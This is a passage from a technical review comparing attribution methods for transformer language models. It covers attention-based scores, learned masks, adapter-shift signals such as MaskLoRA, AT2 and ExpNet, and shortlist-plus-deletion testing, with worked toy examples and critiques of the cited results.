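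Neither explanation would have been enough alone. The toy model has Shapley values of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. A model with the score (a + b)/2 + c has the same values, but it reaches its full score only when both A and B are present. A preserving mask distinguishes the two models because it keeps all three tokens only in the second.

The best objection is that an analyst can explain almost any pattern after the fact. S and B have the same pattern in run 1 for unrelated reasons, and in the bioinformatics case study low attention could have been evidence against either the mask or attention. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* notes that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which of several conflicting explanations to trust. Sarpong and Commey partly answer the objection by arguing that analysts should investigate a disagreement before drawing conclusions from it.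 On that view, a pattern is useful if it leads to a test that could prove the proposed explanation wrong.

Another response is to choose the method that fits the question. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple function g that imitates the model f on altered copies of an input x₀:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

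G is the set of allowed simple functions, ξ is a random alteration, and ℓ measures the mismatch. Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, fit this formula and differ only in the alterations and mismatch measure they use.

In the toy model, let G be the set of all weighted sums of a, b and c plus a constant. Fitting a function in G to the full text and its single deletions gives 1 + c, which is exact for those texts but predicts 2 instead of 1 when only A and B are missing. Fitting to the empty text and single additions gives a + b + c, which is also exact for the texts used but predicts 3 instead of 2 for the full text. Every function in G has an error of at least 0.25 on some combination of tokens, and 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + c never exceeds that error.

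Han and colleagues generalise this in a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one set of alterations, its largest error on some other set is at least as great as that unavoidable limit. They recommend methods that would recover the model exactly if the model were in G. This advice helps the analyst choose a deletion test, because the analyst has to decide which alterations the question is about. It does not help the analyst choose among attention, masks and adapter shifts, since none of them is among the eight methods, and neither attention nor shift is designed to approximate the output.

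*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a single explanation reveals nothing about a complex model unless one can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. For example, the function 1 + c fits the toy model's single deletions, but it would fit equally well if the model never read A or B. The paper suggests supplying more information than one explanation of one input, but leaves open whether this could make explanations good enough for audits. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist helps readers see which assumptions an explanation depends on, but it cannot establish that they are true.

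The strictest response is to trust only interventions, meaning experiments that change the input or the network and record the output. Attention weights and adapter shifts describe an unaltered run, so they cannot show what the output depends on. The main difficulty is that interventions can disagree too. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines this for models that detect floods in radar images, where altering the image differently can change the explanation even within a single method. It cites the older practice of covering parts of an image with a grey square, where changing the size of the square can change which regions are highlighted.

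Networks can also compensate for what an intervention removes. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* reports that feed-forward layers help promote the answers when the last position can no longer attend to itself. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found two interchangeable routes in a model that reads an image and writes a series of answers separated by commas. When the comma could not attend to the previous answer in layers 0 to 24, the model kept the correct next answer in 96.9 percent of cases. Blocking the same attention in layers 20 to 35 instead gave the same percentage. Either partial block alone would have suggested that the connection hardly mattered, but when that attention was blocked entirely, the model repeated its previous answer in 67.8 percent of cases.

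Chen and colleagues answer this objection by combining removal from an intact model with restoration in a corrupted one, and selecting the connections that matter in either test. In GPT-2 small, removing the connections found by this combined search damaged performance more than removing the same number found by removal alone, so the combined search had missed less. The combined search also gave more stable results. On one task, learned masks of 1,000 connections differed between seeds by about 90 more connections on average when training used removal alone.

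The combined search's only advantage is that it finds duplicates, since the connections it selected did not reproduce the model's output noticeably better. Applying it to tokens also adds a new risk, because restoring words one at a time starts from a nearly empty text, which may be even less natural than a sentence with one word missing.

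## Ways of combining the signals

The simplest combination is an average. It works when every score equals the same true value plus a random error. If k scores have errors of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If each score's error has variance σ², the average of three scores has an error variance of 0.33σ² when the errors are independent and 0.73σ² when their pairwise correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, averaging more scores cannot reduce the variance below 0.6σ².

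Attention weights, learned masks and adapter shifts measure different things, so averaging them can mislead. In the invented review "The wooden acting was terrible", averaging the three rankings puts "wooden" and "terrible" joint first, each with an average rank of 2. But deleting "terrible" lowers the probability of a negative label by 0.21, compared with only 0.01 for "wooden". Fine-tuning also affected the two words differently, with "wooden" having by far the larger adapter shift. Better measurements would not break the tie, because it does not come from random error.

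Averaging is safer within one signal, for example over masks from several random seeds, but it can still mislead. In the toy model with the score max(a, b) + c, half the runs might keep A and the other half B. The averaged mask would give each of them 0.5, even though the model needs one or the other in full.

Other fixed rules can improve on averaging. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the largest attention weight m that any head gives a token in each layer, converts it to 0.8m + 0.2, and multiplies the results across layers. A token therefore scores high only if some head attends to it strongly in nearly every layer.

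The rule of multiplying maximum attention weights was tested with Llama-3.1-8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.601 for ranking the answer's tokens above the rest, while attention rollout scored 0.147. In a deletion test, it scored 0.315, close to the 0.323 of a gradient-based method that needs more computation, while rollout scored 0.082. However, the rule should also give high scores to attention sinks, because some head probably attends strongly to the first token in most layers.

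### Learning which attention heads to use

Attention heads serve different functions, so a learned rule can weight some more heavily than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates this with a question about a player's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head in Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances that the model mentioned in its answer, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the text.

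Their method, AT2, gives each head a weight θ and scores token i as

score(i) = Σₗₕ θₗₕ aₗₕ(i)

where aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the token, averaged over the words of the response under study. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means fitting 1,024 weights.

To fit the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 prompts, each time blocking attention to a random half of the tokens. They recorded the probability of the original response and adjusted the weights until the summed scores of the remaining tokens tracked the response's log-odds as closely as possible. The weights started equal, so training began from plain average attention.

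"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tests AT2 on three models, including a reasoning model whose answers it traces back to intermediate thoughts. It measures how far the response's log-probability falls when the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences are removed, and how well the scores predict the effects of random deletions. AT2 beat average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each prompt, which requires at least 32 runs per prompt. Attention-head weights learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

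Training AT2 takes about 64,000 model runs, but scoring a new response afterward takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 prompts, AT2 has therefore used less computation in total, including training, than a method that uses 32 runs per prompt.

AT2 connects attention to the output by learning from deletion effects, so it also has the faults of its deletion test, including any disturbance from missing text. Deleting half the tokens at random can reveal duplicated evidence that deleting one token at a time can miss. In the toy model, the best linear fit to these random deletions gives A and B 0.5 each, although deleting either one alone has no effect.

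The same approach could combine attention with adapter shift by adding each token's shift as another input and fitting the weights to the difference between deletion effects with the adapter on and off. Unlike in a plain average, all the inputs would then help predict one quantity. With the same number of prompts and deletions, generating the training data would take about 128,000 runs.

### Learning from human highlights

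*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes ExpNet, a method for explaining BERT classifiers. ExpNet also learns from attention weights, but it trains on words that people or a language model marked as important. For each token, it takes the last layer's attention weights between that token and the classification token, in both directions and in each of 12 heads, which gives 24 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a probability that the token is important.

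The training data consisted of 8,042 hateful or offensive posts with human highlights, and 5,971 film review sentences and 2,426 ungrammatical sentences with highlights from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of these tasks at a time and tested it on the third, using human highlights for every test. These are the F1 scores for matching the highlighted words:

| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hateful or offensive posts |
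|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Average last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

On grammar, random highlighting beat all 12 established methods, so comparing ExpNet with them is not very informative. The lower end of ExpNet's 95 percent confidence interval on grammar is 0.389, barely above the random score. The established methods may have scored low because each had to mark 15 tokens, which may be most of a short sentence.

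ExpNet takes little compute to use because it needs only one run of the classifier and a tiny extra network. Most of the effort goes into collecting the annotators' highlights. Mihaila prefers highlights to deletion tests because deletion produces unnatural text and networks can compensate for missing words. Both problems are real, but training on highlights improves plausibility, while AT2 aims at faithfulness. Mihaila accepts that ExpNet's results reflect annotators' reasoning and are not ground truth.

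### Attention inside Shapley values

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of tokens. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) replaces those outputs with values calculated from attention.

They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to that weight. After setting negative gradients to zero, they average the products over all heads and layers. This gives a table M with one entry for each pair of positions. They then define the value of a set of tokens in three ways:

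- the sum of the entries from the classification token to each token in the set;
- the sum of Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ over all pairs of tokens in the set;
- the sum of the larger of Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ over those pairs.

Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that under the first definition, a token's Shapley value is its entry in M, because the token adds the same amount to every set. They also derive a short formula for the second definition. They claim that the third has no such formula because taking a maximum is not linear, so for longer texts they estimate the values from 100 sampled sets.

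The maximum for each pair of tokens depends on two fixed numbers, whatever else the set contains. Each pair's value therefore splits equally between its two tokens, and a token's Shapley value is half the total value of its pairs, apart from a small correction for single-token sets. This makes sampling unnecessary, which matters because the choice of sampling scheme had a large effect on the results. On long film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.059 with one scheme and 0.120 with another.

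The next table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) for BERT classifiers. SHAP is a widely used method that estimates Shapley values by hiding parts of the input and running the model.

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention times gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
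| Attention between pairs times gradients | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The Shapley calculation changes nothing in the best attention-based version, whose advantage comes from the gradients and from using only the classification token's attention. This version needs one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many forward passes. SHAP still had slightly better sufficiency on all three datasets.

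Grad-ELLM, the method of Huang and Chan, adapts the combination of attention and gradients to text generators and also includes the value vectors. In each layer, token i's score is

max(0, λᵢ (g·vᵢ))

where λᵢ is a rescaled similarity between query and key, vᵢ is the value vector, and g is the gradient of the next token's score with respect to the attention output. A contribution weight measures how far a value points in the direction of the layer's output. Grad-ELLM instead measures how far it points in a direction that makes the chosen word more likely. This brings the score closer to the model's prediction.

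### A mask built from adapter shifts

Rafiuddin (2026), in *MaskLoRA*, uses adapter shifts to decide which tokens a model should keep. The main aim is speed, since a model that drops half its input has less to compute, but Rafiuddin also presents the kept tokens as an explanation. MaskLoRA works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and attach a LoRA adapter, by default of rank 8, to the attention and feed-forward matrices.
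2. Measure each token's hidden-state shift in each layer and divide it by the average shift in that layer. Averaging the results across layers gives the token's score, ŝᵢ.
3. Draw a soft mask m̃ from Hard Concrete gates and run the adapted model on the masked text.
4. Train the adapter and the gates together.
5. For a new text, ignore the gates and keep the k tokens with the highest scores. Alternatively, keep every token above a threshold that preserves a chosen share of tokens on other texts.

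The loss in step 4 is

L = CE(y, q) + λ E‖m̃‖₀ + γ KL(p ‖ q) + η Σᵢ ŝᵢm̃ᵢ

Here p is the model's output on the full text, q is its output on the masked text, and y is the correct answer. The first term trains the model to answer correctly from the masked text. The second penalises keeping tokens, and the third penalises departures from p. The constants λ, γ and η weight the last three terms.

Rafiuddin calls the fourth term "subspace concentration" and intends it to focus the mask on tokens that the adapter shifts. As printed, the term does the opposite, because keeping a token with a score of 1.8 adds 1.8η to the loss, while keeping one with a score of 0.2 adds only 0.2η. Training would therefore favour dropping the high-scoring tokens that step 5 keeps. The plus sign may be a mistake for a minus, particularly since removing the term made the results worse.

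It is also unclear which shift Rafiuddin measured. The definition in step 2 requires running the full text with the adapter on and off. The compute estimate covers only the matrix shift, ‖ΔWx‖, which still requires the hidden states from one full run. Yet the reported speedup at 50 percent retention is 1.78 times, including scoring time. Running the full text through every layer and then running the masked text could not be faster than one full run, so the timed version presumably used a score that takes less compute.

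### What MaskLoRA's results show

Rafiuddin compared ways of selecting half the tokens, using BERT and RoBERTa models on sentiment, inference and question-answering tasks. Sufficiency here is the share of the original performance that remains when the model is given only the selected tokens, so higher is better. Necessity is the share of predictions that change when the model is given only the other half. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs on the full text and its outputs on the selected tokens.

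| Selection method | Sufficiency | Necessity | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskLoRA | 99.2% | 59.3% | 0.071 |
| MaskLoRA without the KL term | 98.9% | 52.0% | 0.140 |
| MaskLoRA without the concentration term | 99.0% | 52.5% | 0.086 |
| Adapter shifts, with no gates in training | 98.7% | 54.1% | 0.090 |
| Learned mask without LoRA | 98.8% | 49.7% | 0.095 |
| Highest attention | 98.5% | 42.3% | 0.113 |
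| Largest gradients | 98.1% | 36.9% | 0.118 |

Sufficiency barely distinguishes the methods, because even the worst selection preserved 98.1 percent of performance at this retention level. Necessity distinguishes them more clearly. But even with MaskLoRA, removing the selected half left about 41 percent of predictions unchanged, so the remaining text often contained enough evidence too. The comparison also lacks a necessity score for random selection.

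MaskLoRA leads the learned mask without LoRA by 9.6 percentage points, but that mask also lacks the KL and concentration terms, so adapter shifts alone do not explain the lead. When Rafiuddin removed just one of these terms from MaskLoRA, the lead shrank to between 2 and 3 points.

The version without gates in training is more relevant to someone auditing an existing adapter. Its necessity of 54.1 percent is well above attention's and somewhat above the learned mask's. This is the clearest evidence in the study that adapter shifts help find tokens that affect the output.

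When used as an explanation, the full method also risks the leakage that Jethani and colleagues found, because it trains the adapter and the mask together. The KL term discourages differences between the two outputs but does not rule out leakage.

Other changes had smaller effects. Lowering the rank to 4 reduced accuracy by 0.4 points, while raising it to 16 added only 0.1. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points with adapters only on attention matrices, compared with 0.9 with adapters only on feed-forward matrices.

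### The missing assumption in the bound

Rafiuddin supports the selection rule with an upper limit on how much the output can change:

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ C Σ ŝᵢ, summed over the dropped tokens

C is a constant. If the limit holds, keeping the tokens with the highest scores makes it as low as possible.

Dropping "terrible" from the film review lowers the probability of a negative label from 0.97 to 0.76, a KL divergence of 0.17. If the adapter does not move the word, its score is zero, and the limit wrongly implies that dropping it leaves the output unchanged. An untrained adapter is an even clearer counterexample. It moves no token, so every score is zero, and the limit would imply that deleting the whole text has no effect.

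The proof avoids this problem with an extra assumption, which Rafiuddin calls "subspace alignment". It requires the output's sensitivity to erasing a token to be no greater than a constant times the token's shift. Under this assumption, a token that the adapter does not shift cannot matter to the output. The main statement of the result omits the assumption, although the proof relies heavily on it.

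Rafiuddin offers some empirical support. The shift's correlation with a gradient-based measure of how sensitive the output is to each token was 0.68 in layers 6 to 8 and 0.65 in layers 9 to 11. The higher figure means that one measure accounts for about 46 percent of the variance in the other. This relationship is useful, but the limit holds only if the assumption is true for every dropped token.

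The assumption may be roughly true in the main experiments because the adapter has to learn most of the task there. The original BERT and RoBERTa models can represent words, but they have not learned to label sentiment or mark answers in a passage, and their weights stay frozen. The tokens the adapter shifts are therefore likely to be the ones that matter. A large text generator can often do a task before fine-tuning, so it is more likely to rely on tokens that the adapter does not shift.

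Rafiuddin's results for text generators show smaller losses than this reasoning might suggest. Llama-type models lost at most 1 point on multiple-choice questions at 50 percent retention and about 1.5 points at 30 percent. But Rafiuddin reports no competing selection method for these models, so the losses could be small because the prompts contained many unnecessary tokens. A stronger test would compare shifts with attention and random selection on tasks that the base model already does well.

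In a separate test, MaskLoRA kept half the tokens and retained 85.3 percent of the words that human annotators had marked as essential. Random selection would retain about 50 percent, so the scores carry information, although this test measures plausibility.

Rafiuddin's stated limitations are consistent with the problem with the bound. The method can drop weak early clues in questions that need several steps of reasoning, and its results depend on the rank, the threshold and the location of the adapters. Rafiuddin introduces the shift as a "causal probe" but warns in the limitations section against treating the scores as causal ground truth.

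### A shortlist followed by a deletion test

Researchers can also use the signals in sequence. They first select candidate tokens with signals that take little compute, then run the adapter-by-token test to determine which of those tokens matter. The signals no longer need a common scale because they are only used to choose which tokens to test.

Testing every token in a 500-token prompt takes 2 × (500 + 1) = 1,002 model runs, while testing a shortlist of 20 takes 2 × (20 + 1) = 42. The two runs on the full prompt, with the adapter on and off, also provide the attention weights and hidden-state shifts used to choose the shortlist, so choosing it adds no runs. Fitting a new mask usually takes many training steps and could use more compute than the shortlist saves, but a mask predictor that is already trained takes little compute to use.

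The shortlist should combine the top tokens from each signal instead of taking the tokens with the highest average score across signals. An analyst might take seven tokens by contribution weight, seven by adapter shift, and six whose attention changed most when the adapter was switched on. The last group covers tokens that the adapter does not shift but that other positions attend to more strongly when it is on.

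Testing only the shortlisted tokens cannot reveal an important token that was left off the list. In the toy model, C has both low attention and a small shift, so those two signals would miss it. To check for missed tokens, the analyst can divide the other 480 tokens into 24 blocks of 20 and delete one block at a time with the adapter on and off. This adds 48 runs, for a total of 90. If deleting a block has a large effect with the adapter on or off, or if the two effects differ greatly, the analyst can test the block's tokens separately with 40 more runs.

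Block deletion can still miss duplicated evidence in different blocks, and tokens with opposite effects can cancel within one block. Deleting pairs of tokens addresses the first problem, but the number of runs grows quickly with prompt length. A prompt of 500 tokens has 124,750 pairs, so testing each pair with the adapter on and off would take 249,500 runs. The 20 tokens on the shortlist have 190 pairs, which take 380 runs.
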